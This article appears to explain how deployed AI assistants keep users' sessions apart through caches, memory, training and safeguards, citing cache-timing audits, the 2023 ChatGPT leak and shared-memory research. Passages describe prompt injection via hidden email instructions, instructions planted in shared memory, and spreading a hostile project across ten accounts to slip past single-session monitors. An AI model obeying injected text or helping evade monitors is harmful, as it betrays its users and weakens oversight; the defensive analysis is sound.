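# Session isolation, cross-user learning and misuse detection in deployed AI assistants

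## What users of a shared assistant have in common

One company, the provider, runs an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for millions of users. Each user works in a session, which is one conversation or one task that the assistant carries out as an agent, together with the text that has built up in it (its context). Session isolation is the rule that nothing from one user's session can reach another user's. Providers relax this rule in some parts of their systems because some of what they store or learn from one session is useful in later ones. This shared state can make the assistant cheaper to run or better at its work. It can also be the only way to notice that someone has spread a harmful project over many sessions.

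### One model, many requests

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute what is likely to come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single user's request. Serving people one by one would leave the chips idle most of the time, so the serving software groups requests from many users into a batch and fetches the weights once for all of them. Large providers run many identical copies of a model, so its users get answers computed from the same weights even when different copies handle their requests.

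Answering a request does not change those numbers, and the model retains nothing of the exchange afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A conversation feels continuous because ordinary software keeps the transcript and sends it again with every new message. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool built on its Claude models, re-sends its standing instructions, the project details, every earlier message and every tool result each time the user types a line. The University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information*, written for beginners, stresses that developers who call a model directly have to arrange this themselves.

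If a nurse mentions in her first message that the ward has twelve beds and asks in her fifth how many are free, the model can answer because the fifth request contains the first message. In a new session the next morning, the model no longer has that number unless the software saved a note and added it to the new prompt. Likewise, the nurse's messages can affect a programmer's answers only through a mechanism such as stored text that software adds to the programmer's prompt, a round of training that changes the model's weights, or a change to the filters around the model.

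In one small exception, shared hardware allows one user's traffic to alter the wording of another user's reply, though none of the first user's content comes with it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this happens. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the word the model picks. SGLang, the program that serves the model, has a mode that removes the effect, but it makes requests take about a third longer on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging.

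### A hospital, a software firm and ten accounts

Three very different customers might use the same assistant. The first is a hospital where two thousand staff use it, including doctors who summarise patients' notes. The second is a software firm with three hundred programmers, whose agents write and test code. The firm also sells a help-desk chatbot that runs on the same model. The third is one person who wants to break into company networks and has opened ten accounts under ten names. This person uses one account to ask how a certain login system works, another to get help with a script that scans a network, and a third to request a polite email to an IT department. No single request reveals this aim, because any of them could have come from the software firm.

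An account is an identity, usually a login or an access key, that the provider uses to record activity and can suspend. An organisation is a customer that holds a group of accounts under one contract and one set of controls. The provider therefore sees the hospital as one organisation with two thousand accounts, and the would-be intruder as ten unrelated accounts. One account can also serve many people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts anyone who submits input as a user, including the end users of products that other companies build on Claude. Somebody who types a complaint into the software firm's chatbot is therefore a user but has no account with the provider, and thousands of such people may use the assistant through a single access key. The policy also forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection, but having ten accounts does not by itself show that purpose.

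Disclosure and influence can both cause problems between these customers. Disclosure occurs when one user's information reaches another, as when a patient's diagnosis appears in an answer to a programmer. Influence occurs when one user's activity changes how the assistant behaves toward another, whether or not any information leaks. If the ten accounts all gave top ratings to insecure code, and the assistant then began to write such code for the software firm, no private information would have leaked, and a filter that strips out names and diagnoses would have had nothing to remove.

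### The channels

Constantly re-sending transcripts is wasteful, so providers use a prompt cache, which stores intermediate computation for text the model has already processed. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses the stored results and computes only what is new. According to OpenAI, its cache holds numerical states rather than the words themselves, keeps these states for at most 24 hours, and cuts the price of the reused input by up to 95%. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes similar rules, with lifetimes of five minutes or an hour. Neither company shares a cache between organisations, and at both, using cached results does not change how the model generates its reply.

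A cache hit makes a response faster and cheaper. A user can therefore submit a guess at what someone else in the same organisation has written and look for signs that the text was already in the cache. OpenAI calls this cache-hit probing and suggests that firms with many customers of their own, like the one with the help-desk chatbot, give each customer a separate cache key. A more serious risk is that a faulty cache could give a user someone else's data directly.

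Memory works by saving text and adding it to later prompts. Personal memory is a set of notes about one user that the assistant uses only for that user. It should not carry information between users, but that depends on the software fetching the right person's notes. Microsoft advises developers to enforce this separation with deterministic code outside the model, since an instruction in the prompt is not a reliable barrier. Keeping the hospital's notes out of a programmer's prompts is safer than including them and telling the model not to reveal them.

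Shared memory, by contrast, holds notes from several users' sessions and makes them available to all of those users. The software firm might store a note on how to fix a build error that everyone runs into. A wrong or malicious note reaches other users just as easily, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory that later influence other users.

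Feedback training means updating the model on users' conversations, ratings or other reactions. It changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the new version. Business customers' data is mostly excluded. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, and Microsoft likewise requires permission for the models it hosts. The ten accounts may well not be covered by such terms.

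Providers also keep logs for monitors, which are safety systems that check sessions for signs of misuse. A single-session monitor evaluates one session at a time, while a cross-session monitor evaluates sessions together, often across accounts. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It distinguishes these logs, which exist for enforcement, from application state, the data that a feature has to store to work, such as a saved conversation. Application state can be included in a later prompt.

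The last and least obvious channel is safeguard settings, the filters and thresholds that decide what the assistant refuses. One setting usually covers many customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic, not the customer, determines the scope and sensitivity of the guardrails on those two models. If the ten accounts lead a provider to tighten its filter on network scanning, the assistant may refuse requests from the software firm's own security team the following week. The team may instead be switched to a different model. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a request flagged by a safety classifier can go to a fallback model, and the session then continues on that model. Anthropic lets some users in fields such as security research apply for adjusted safeguards, which reduces the effect for those it approves.

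| Channel | Can user A's input reach user B's output? | How fast? | Disclosure or influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Not in the wording; B may get a faster or cheaper reply to text that A has already sent | Within seconds, until the entry expires | Disclosure |
| Personal memory | No, as long as the software fetches the right person's notes | In A's own next session; in B's only after a fault | Disclosure |
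| Shared memory | Yes, as text in B's prompt | As soon as the software has saved the note and B's request retrieves it | Both |
| Feedback training | Yes, through the weights | When the provider releases the retrained model, often weeks or months later | Mostly influence; disclosure if the model repeats training text |
| Monitoring logs | Not directly, since the logs do not enter B's prompt | Only through a later change in safeguards | Disclosure, if the log store leaks |
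| Safeguard settings | Yes; B may meet a refusal because of what A did | When the provider changes the setting | Influence |

The slow channel, training, is also the hardest to repair. Cache entries expire within a day or so, and an administrator can delete a bad note in a minute. But if the model learns something wrong in training, nobody can simply delete it from the weights, so it stays until the provider retrains the model or goes back to an older version.

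### What the model receives and what the provider reads

An assistant may have no access to other people's conversations even though its provider compares them, a distinction people easily miss. Microsoft says the models it hosts are stateless and that one customer's prompts are not available to other customers. It also monitors the same traffic for abuse, looking for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms. When the monitoring system finds such signs, it may select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then, where necessary, by authorised employees. Those employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

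So a doctor's summary might never be included in a programmer's prompt but still be shown to a reviewer. That would not be disclosure as defined above, because the reviewer is not another user. The hospital may still object, but its objection would be about how far it trusts the provider, and stronger isolation between customers would not resolve it.

The split also limits what the assistant can do about misuse. When the fifth of the ten accounts asks its question, the model has only that session's text, so however capable it is, it cannot connect the question with the previous four, whereas a cross-session monitor can. The monitor's findings affect users through enforcement, which under Anthropic's policy ranges from a warning to slower or limited access to account closure. Some customers arrange for the provider to store no prompts or replies (zero data retention), which weakens the monitor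 but does not change how isolated the model is.

### The trade-off

One argument for strict separation is that the hospital's patient notes are of no legitimate use to the provider's other customers, and a leaked diagnosis cannot be made private again. A ban on all sharing is also easy to state and audit. Every exception requires a judgement about which text is harmless, and a rare symptom with a date may identify a patient even if the text doesn't name them. Separation also prevents ten accounts from damaging anyone else's assistant, without the provider having to work out which users are honest.

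Much of this applies to logs as well as to memory and training. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. They have to tell their own customers about each new company that holds the data, and rules restrict who may look at material such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Comparing sessions also puts innocent people under suspicion, because the software firm's security staff ask much the same questions every day as the intruder does.

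The intruder's ten accounts show why sharing can help. If a monitor judges each session alone and the provider then discards it, every one of the intruder's requests passes, because they are suspicious only in combination. Anthropic made this argument when it introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model, saying that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so detection needs data kept long enough to compare. Customers also benefit. A thief with a stolen hospital key looks like the hospital in any one session, but the provider can detect the thief by comparing the activity with the hospital's usual traffic.

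Sharing also helps an assistant improve. Three hundred programmers may run into the same error in the same week, and without shared memory or feedback training, the last gets no benefit from what the first found out. The hospital has a stake in this too. If its doctors keep correcting the same mistaken dose conversion and the corrections aren't used to improve the assistant, other hospitals will receive the same mistake. This harm is hard to count, unlike a leak with a known victim and date, because the people who suffer it seldom learn that somebody had already found the answer.

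Some of the conflict between isolation and misuse detection disappears when memory and logs are considered separately. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends both isolating an agent's memory per user and session and logging prompts and tool calls so that staff can investigate incidents. These measures are compatible because the memory is for the model to use, while the logs are for investigators. Deciding whose records to keep is harder. A provider cannot keep records only on the person with ten accounts, because it has to compare records across accounts to find those ten. It could exempt the hospital, whose identity it knows, but the exemption would also cover anyone who stole the hospital's key.

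## How sessions are kept apart and how the separation has failed

When a doctor at the hospital asks the assistant to summarise a patient's notes, her request passes through about seven stages on the provider's side. The systems at each stage also handle other users' requests. Each stage separates sessions in its own way, so a fault in one can undo the separation even when the others work.

### The path of a request

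The hospital's software sends the request through the provider's API, the interface that lets other programs call the model. It attaches a key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. A large customer can divide its organisation into workspaces, and according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, each key belongs to one workspace and gives access only to the resources inside it. AWS's *Projects and workspaces on the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a similar boundary for customers who use the models through Amazon's cloud. Every later check relies on the identity established at sign-in, so someone who steals the key passes all of them, but only within that key's workspace. This is a good reason for the hospital to give the wards and the payroll office separate workspaces.

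Software then assembles the prompt, using the doctor's account identifier to fetch her earlier messages and any saved notes from a database. If it fetches the wrong record, another user's text ends up in her prompt. The model will treat that text as part of her conversation, because nothing in it shows whose it is.

Many assistants also search a store of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. Search software ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of who may read them. The best match for a question about a rare cancer may be in another department's files. The software therefore has to filter by owner before the passages reach the model, for the same reason that Microsoft wants memory separated by code and not by an instruction in the prompt. For agents that work inside a company's ChatGPT workspace, access follows the identity, role, app and connector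 controls that administrators already use, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Mistakes in existing permissions carry over under such an arrangement, so an agent can find in seconds a folder that somebody accidentally shared with the whole hospital years ago.

The server then checks the prompt cache, and the model generates the reply in a batch with other customers' requests. Each request has its own intermediate results, and the serving program must track which results belong to which request. An error in this tracking could send the doctor's summary to someone else, and customers can't inspect the program to rule that out.

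When the assistant runs code or opens a website, it does so in a sandbox, a closed-off computer or container that holds only that session's files. Some tools run on the customer's side instead. With computer use, for example, screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A broken sandbox is worse than a misdirected reply because escaped code could change another customer's files as well as read them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises giving an agent the fewest tools and permissions it needs, with read-only access where possible. This limits the damage whichever barrier fails.

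Finally, the provider may log the exchange. Logs bring together text that the earlier stages kept apart, so separation then depends on who can open them. Copies can also remain in cached schemas, which developers supply to specify the fields and values allowed in the model's answer. Anthropic caches these schemas separately from messages, without the protections it gives health information in prompts, and tells customers to keep patient details out of them. If a hospital listed its patients' names as the permitted values of a field, those names would be stored in the less protected cache.

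### What a prompt cache holds

For every token in a prompt, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to draw on their content. In the models behind chat assistants, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. The keys and values for the opening of a prompt are therefore the same whatever follows, so the server can store and reuse them.

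The server can reuse stored keys and values only for the opening that two prompts share, because those for each word depend on the words before it. If the first words differ, it can reuse nothing. Anthropic keeps the keys and values in memory, not on disk, along with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. The server finds an entry by comparing hashes.

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input to Claude Fable 5.2, $10 per million to process and cache input for five minutes, and 20 cents per million to reuse it. A provider that ran one cache for all its customers could process a widely used set of instructions once and reuse the result for everyone.

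With such a cache, however, a stranger outside the organisation could also use cache-hit probing. An unusually quick reply would suggest that someone else had sent text with the same opening in the past few minutes. This is a timing attack, in the same family as the well-known Meltdown and Spectre attacks on processor chips. The stranger cannot read the other person's text, only confirm a guess about it, but that can be harmful if the text is, say, a standard referral letter with one patient's name filled in.

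### The 2025 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked whether real providers had this problem. They tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. Their prompts were long strings of random letters that no other customer would have sent, so any cached copy would come from their own traffic. They compared response times for text that one of their accounts had recently sent with response times for fresh text. Without a cache, the times should look alike. The team reported a cache only when a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tries. They tested first with a single user, then with two users in one organisation, and finally with two unrelated customers.

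The team detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of these: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the problem was in an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, not in the chat models the team tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. Both companies had already documented this, which is good evidence that the method works.

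Detecting that a provider has a shared cache is easier than telling whether a particular reply came from it. Most of the affected services scored around 0.8 on a measure where 1 means that fast replies can be perfectly separated from slow ones. The score fell to the level of guessing for very short prompts, so the method put long documents at much greater risk than one-line questions.

Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word. After one wrong token, every later guess fails, and testing a guess adds it to the cache, which contaminates any repeat measurement. An earlier team had succeeded in a simulation on a local machine, where they cleared the cache between attempts and took more than 200 measurements per token. Gu's team considers such attacks unlikely to be a real threat at present, but expects standard templates with a blank for personal details to be an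 easier target.

Caching affected the output as well as the response time. When OpenAI's embedding model reused cached work, the numbers it returned differed slightly from the usual ones, in about the fourth or fifth decimal place. The researchers suspect that the cache stored its contents at lower precision. One defence they discuss is to delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. This would hide the difference in speed and still save the provider computing, but it would not hide the difference in output.

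### Separate caches and what they cost

The team notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

Anthropic now separates caches between workspaces as well as between organisations, except on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud, where it separates them only between organisations. Two departments of the same hospital with separate workspaces would therefore share a cache when using Claude through Bedrock, but not through Anthropic's own API.

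Inside that boundary, nobody needs to time responses to detect a cache hit, because Anthropic's API reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache, a figure customers need to understand their bills. The API sends the figure to the program that made the request, so people typing into the software firm's help-desk chatbot would still have to judge by response speed. Guessing is also harder because Anthropic does not cache prompts shorter than 512 tokens on its newest models, and it stores entries only at points the customer or the software has marked. A guess with one wrong word before the mark therefore gets no cache hit, just like a guess with every word wrong.

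Gu and colleagues argue that giving each user a separate cache would preserve many of the speed benefits, since two people seldom send long prompts with the same opening, but they did not measure this. Their argument is probably right for the doctor, whose prompts consist mostly of one patient's notes and her own earlier messages, but it is wrong for the help-desk chatbot, where every prompt begins with the same instructions from the software firm.

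Suppose those instructions run to 10,000 tokens, and a thousand customers ask one question each in quick succession. At the Fable 5.2 prices, processing the instructions costs about $2.10 in total with a shared cache. If each customer has a separate cache, none of them reuses a stored entry, and the total is $100, or $80 if the firm doesn't use caching at all. Every customer also waits while the model processes all 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's workspaces can't solve this, since an organisation can have at most a hundred.

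The firm would do better to mark only the end of its own instructions for caching. Customers' words then never enter the cache, and a fast reply shows only that somebody else has used the chatbot recently. However, the server must process each customer's conversation afresh at every turn. This extra processing costs little for short help-desk chats but would be very expensive for a programmer's agent that re-sends hours of work with each step.

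### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

The best-documented failure of separation also involved a cache, though a more ordinary one. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and published a technical account the same week.

ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory, so that they did not have to query the main database for every request. This cache did not hold the model's intermediate computation. The servers reached Redis through an open-source library, redis-py, which kept a pool of connections and reused them for different people's requests. Each connection returned answers in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request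 to use that connection could receive it.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, so the user saw an error message. Occasionally the type matched, and the server accepted another person's data as valid. The fault became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 20, when OpenAI accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests by changing its server software.

Besides the titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., a subscriber who opened the subscription management page might also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails containing the card type and last four digits went to the wrong people. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI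 said that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in those nine hours, and believed that the number whose data someone actually saw was extremely low.

The fault was in a component that matched answers to requests by their order, without checking whose they were. Sign-in worked, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the database held wrong records. The language model was not involved, so no safety training could have prevented the fault. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it.

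### Agents with their own computers

A chat assistant may need a sandbox for only a few minutes. An always-on agent keeps working between conversations, and its computer gradually fills with files, cookies and open log-ins, so a breach would expose far more. OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots in September 2026. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reported that each dot works from its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes secure sign-ins and a separate check before a dot acts. Meta's personal agent, Muse, also has its own cloud computer.

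According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, a user can approve a log-in from the password manager 1Password without revealing the password to the model, so the model can't leak it. The model can still use the account, because the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session. The design doesn't protect passwords that users paste into the chat.

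Riley notes that when a dot looks for useful work unprompted, it can read the owner's connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything. At other times, actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information have to pass an automatic review. The user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money or changing a password.

A separate computer keeps one person's dot away from another's files, but it does little about hidden instructions in the material the dot reads. A dot is useful because it reads emails, web pages and documents, which other people write. Someone could send a hospital manager an email with hidden instructions for her dot, a technique known as prompt injection. If the dot obeyed, an outsider would have changed how her assistant behaves without breaching the separation between accounts. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI acknowledges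 its defences reduce this risk without eliminating it.

Sessions belonging to the same owner are less separate. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from its owner's ChatGPT memory. Its context also carries over between channels, so the owner can hand a project begun in a private chat to a team in Slack without briefing the dot again. The dot may then have private details from the chat in its context while it answers the team.

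### What tests can show

A test can prove that separation has failed much more easily than it can prove that separation holds, as the 2025 audit shows. The audit's strict statistical threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but it does not make missed caches unlikely. The audit missed a cache at DeepSeek, whose API reported that cached text was being reused even though response times showed no difference. The API's own figures did confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. The nine providers where Gu and colleagues detected no caching may therefore include others with caches.

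A result also applies only to the service tested. OpenAI's chat and embedding models behaved differently in the same month, and the team tested only one or two models per provider, generally cheap ones. Providers often change their software, so a finding from autumn 2024 is weak evidence about the same provider today.

Rare faults are harder still to find from outside. If a bug misdirects one reply in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a provider that handles a hundred million requests a day would misdirect a hundred replies in that time. The Redis fault depended on cancelled requests, which were much less common before the server change, so a test run the day before could easily have missed it.

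For faults like this, a check on every live request is more useful than a periodic test because it covers real traffic under whatever conditions arise. OpenAI also searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify. An outside auditor or a provider that had kept no records could not have done either.

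## Memory for one user and memory shared by many

Memory lasts much longer than a cache entry because it is meant to carry information from one session to the next. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses the term for any information or working state that outlives a single call to the model and can be used by the agent later. Examples include a saved conversation, a file of project instructions and a store that several agents use.

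### From conversation to note and back

Suppose the doctor tells the assistant on Monday that she wants discharge letters in plain English, with doses in milligrams. She may ask it to remember this. If she doesn't, a model searches the conversation for whatever looks useful for later. The software saves a short note with her account identifier and the date. It also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. Later it may merge the note with older ones, shorten it or delete it.

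On Thursday she asks for another discharge letter. The software computes an embedding of her request, finds the notes whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds those notes to the prompt, so the assistant writes the letter in plain English.

Both steps can go wrong even if every note stays with its owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tested agents in a new session after a user had made a claim in an earlier one. The saved notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. If a doctor wonders aloud whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, a month later her assistant could treat the allergy as established.

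Searching by closeness of meaning also doesn't check whether a note is appropriate to use. If the doctor once mentioned her own migraines, that note may be the closest match for a question about a patient with migraines. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested a simple remedy, dividing one user's notes by subject. Fixed divisions reduced leaks between unrelated subjects in six of seven leading models, and dynamic ones reduced them in all seven.

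### What the main assistants keep

Chat assistants draw on two kinds of memory, saved facts about the user and the history of earlier conversations. According to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika use one or both unless the user opts out, while Mistral's assistant leaves memory off by default. Users can delete saved facts and old conversations, but these are separate steps, so deleting a conversation may leave behind a fact that the assistant took from it.

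An earlier study that Jarin and colleagues cite found that users had initiated only 4% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory, and that 28% of the entries contained personal information.

To find out how much the assistants retain, the team invented two people with 83 personal details each, choosing unusual details that a model was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they mentioned these details in ordinary conversations with five assistants, without asking them to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history and looked for the details in three ways: they opened the list of memories that the product shows its user, asked in general what the assistant remembered, and asked about each detail separately. In a further test they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

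| Assistant | Details stored | Details in the list the user can see | Direct questions that still drew out the detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | none |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

A doctor who checks ChatGPT's list to see what it has stored about her may therefore find only half of it. After deletion, Gemini output none of the information when the team asked directly, but it output a few details in response to indirect prompts.

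The deletion figures are harder to interpret because they differ between two sets of Copilot accounts. In the first set, direct questions had succeeded 24.8% of the time before the final deletion, so deleting the saved facts made almost no difference. In the second set, the rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. A broken delete button would not produce the second result, so delays on Microsoft's side may explain part of the first. Slow deletion could also explain some of the hidden memory, since the team had deleted the chat history before checking what remained.

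That second set of accounts was used to test how the assistants handle pasted text containing words such as "remember" or "save this", as many emails do. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and the share that Claude stored rose from 31% to 47%. Claude had saved no names, phone numbers or similar identifiers from ordinary conversation, but it saved half of those in the pasted text. If a doctor pastes in a colleague's email for a summary, the assistant could save the email's contents to the memory it keeps for her.

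An assistant can also reveal what it remembers about a user to other people when it acts on that user's behalf. In a smaller test, Gemini wrote and sent emails to an outside recipient, and 59 of the 83 stored details appeared in at least one email, although nobody had mentioned those details in that session. The software had fetched the right user's notes, so better separation between accounts would not have prevented this.

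Turning memory off or filtering it heavily can make an assistant's answers worse. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found, in simulations over many sessions, that memory improved the quality of answers but also increased how much the conversations revealed about the user. Filters reduced both. Disclosure grew partly because an assistant that mentions a personal detail invites the user to confirm it or add to it, and the reply goes into memory, where the assistant can draw on it again.

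A default setting alone sometimes turns personal memory into shared memory. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, an agent people can install and run themselves, may put direct messages from different people into one session unless whoever runs it configures stronger isolation. For example, a student in a laboratory might ask the agent to remember that he will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. When another student asks who is free on Friday, the agent may use that memory in its answer, including the reason for his absence.

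### ShareMem: sharing methods but not preferences

The software firm's three hundred programmers would gain more from shared notes than the doctors would. Researchers have studied shared memory less than personal memory. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of agents' memory assume a single user and leave out assistants that serve a whole hospital or workplace.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system built for organisations like the software firm. It separates experience (how to do a task) from preferences (how a particular person wants it done). Each user has a private store of both, and a shared pool holds only experience. When one programmer's agent works out how to add a module to the firm's code, the steps can go into the pool, but her rule for naming files should stay in her private store.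 The shared entry includes a reminder to look up the current user's naming rule.

After a session or a completed task, a language model compares what happened with up to five similar entries in the user's own experience store. It can add, replace or remove an entry, or do nothing, and it is instructed to replace personal values with reminders of this kind. Only these changes go on to the shared pool, where a second step compares them with similar shared entries and separately determines what to change in the pool.

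When a later user starts a task, ShareMem gathers up to 25 candidates from each relevant store, private and shared, ranks them together, and puts the top five in the prompt. Entries about the same website or type of task come first, and less closely related entries only fill the remaining places. The software looks up preferences separately. It retrieves up to ten of the current user's, and the agent can request more as it works. The agent cannot request anyone else's because the software fixes whose preferences it searches.

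The team tested ShareMem on three benchmarks. Mind2Web measures whether an agent picks the right action on recorded web pages. VitaBench 2.0 consists of personal errands such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. In MemoryCode, the agent must write code that follows instructions scattered over many earlier sessions. The scores below are for Qwen 3.6-27B, one of the four models tested, and the last column gives the gain from sharing memory for all four models.

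| Benchmark | No memory | Own preferences | Own preferences and experience | With shared experience | Gain from sharing, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 36.9 | not applicable | 43.1 | 47.2 | 2.4 to 4.1 points |
| VitaBench 2.0 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
| MemoryCode | 2.6 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.2 to 2.9 points |

On VitaBench and MemoryCode, most of the benefit comes from personal memory, which needs no sharing. The gain from sharing is consistent but small, and on Mind2Web it depends on how much relevant experience the user's own agent already has. Hu and colleagues first arranged the tasks so that no user had earlier experience of the website, which produced the 4.1-point gain for Qwen. The gain fell to 1.3 points when about half the tasks were on sites the user's own agent had already worked on, and disappeared when nearly all of them were.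 New starters at the software firm would therefore benefit much more than people who have done the same job for years.

The benefit of sharing memory also depends on the quality of the recorded experience. The Mind2Web entries came from human demonstrations. When the team replaced these with recordings of an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, ShareMem's lead over separate memories shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. A real deployment would have to learn mainly from agents' own attempts.

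The researchers also tested sharing preferences between users, in a variant they call Share-all. They labelled each preference with its owner's name, instructed the model not to apply other people's, and normally gave at least seven of the ten places to the current user's own. When agents failed a task after seeing other users' preferences, the researchers attributed the failure to interference only if the agent had used a specific value from someone else's preferences, the current user's own preferences did not support that value, and using it had directly caused the failure. Interference explained 235 of 6,809 such failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, about 3.4% of each. For Google's Gemma 4 on MemoryCode, the figure was 10.7%.

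Those are shares of failures, not of all tasks, and a language model made the judgments, so the true rate could differ somewhat. Still, the agents applied the wrong person's preferences despite clear labels and an explicit instruction. ShareMem avoids this by not fetching other users' preferences. However, it relies on a language model to keep personal values out of the shared experience, and the audit did not cover that step.

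*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) did test for such leaks, in a system called MIXUA. MIXUA gives each note one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody. Before writing any notes, it splits the record of a session into a private part and a reusable part and sends each to a separate writer. Notes from the private part can go only to their owner's memory, however the writer judges them.

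The team planted invented private facts in the files that agents worked with, then searched the memories that other users could read. At most 0.02% of these searches found a planted fact. Preferences turned up more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of searches depending on the version. With five users and seven agents, the best version of MIXUA passed 89.8% of tasks in the final round, compared with 85.5% for a single memory shared by everyone and 72.0% for no memory. These gains are larger than ShareMem's, partly because agents repeated the same tasks in later rounds. On tasks nobody had attempted before, MIXUA scored 10.1 points higher than no memory. The best version cost about eleven times as much per task as running without memory.

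### When a correct note is wrong for someone else

A note can be accurate, contain nothing private and still mislead the next person. In March, a research team at the hospital asks the assistant how many patients a ward admitted last year, explaining that "last year" means the past twelve months. The assistant writes a database query, gets the right number and saves the exchange to shared memory. A week later, the reporting office asks the same question for an official return, which covers the calendar year. If the assistant reuses the saved query, its answer will cover the wrong period.

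Suppose the ward admitted 100 patients a month throughout 2025, and 130 a month in January and February 2026. The total for calendar year 2025 is 1,200. The total for the twelve months to the end of February 2026 is 1,260, because two months of 130 replace two months of 100. If the assistant reuses the research team's query, the office will report 60 patients too many. A total that is 5% too high still looks plausible, so the office has no reason to suspect that the assistant used a colleague's definition.

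Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often this happens, and one of their cases uses the same ambiguity. They wrote 34 conventions sensible for one user, such as rounding costs to whole numbers or counting each patient once. They paired each with up to three later tasks where it would give the wrong result, and kept only tasks the agent could do correctly with a clean memory. Two of their three test sets used an agent that queries hospital databases and saves past questions with the code that answered them. The third used a simulated Slack workspace in which the agent sees everyone's earlier messages.

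The earlier conversation spoiled 60% of the later runs on the hospital database MIMIC-III, 71% on a second hospital database, eICU, and 57% in Slack. The study shows that an agent can easily mistake one user's convention for a general rule, even when nobody intends any harm. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would run into the problem, because the researchers chose conventions and tasks that would clash. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer ones may be better at noticing that a convention was local.

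Many of the errors were silent. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something was wrong.

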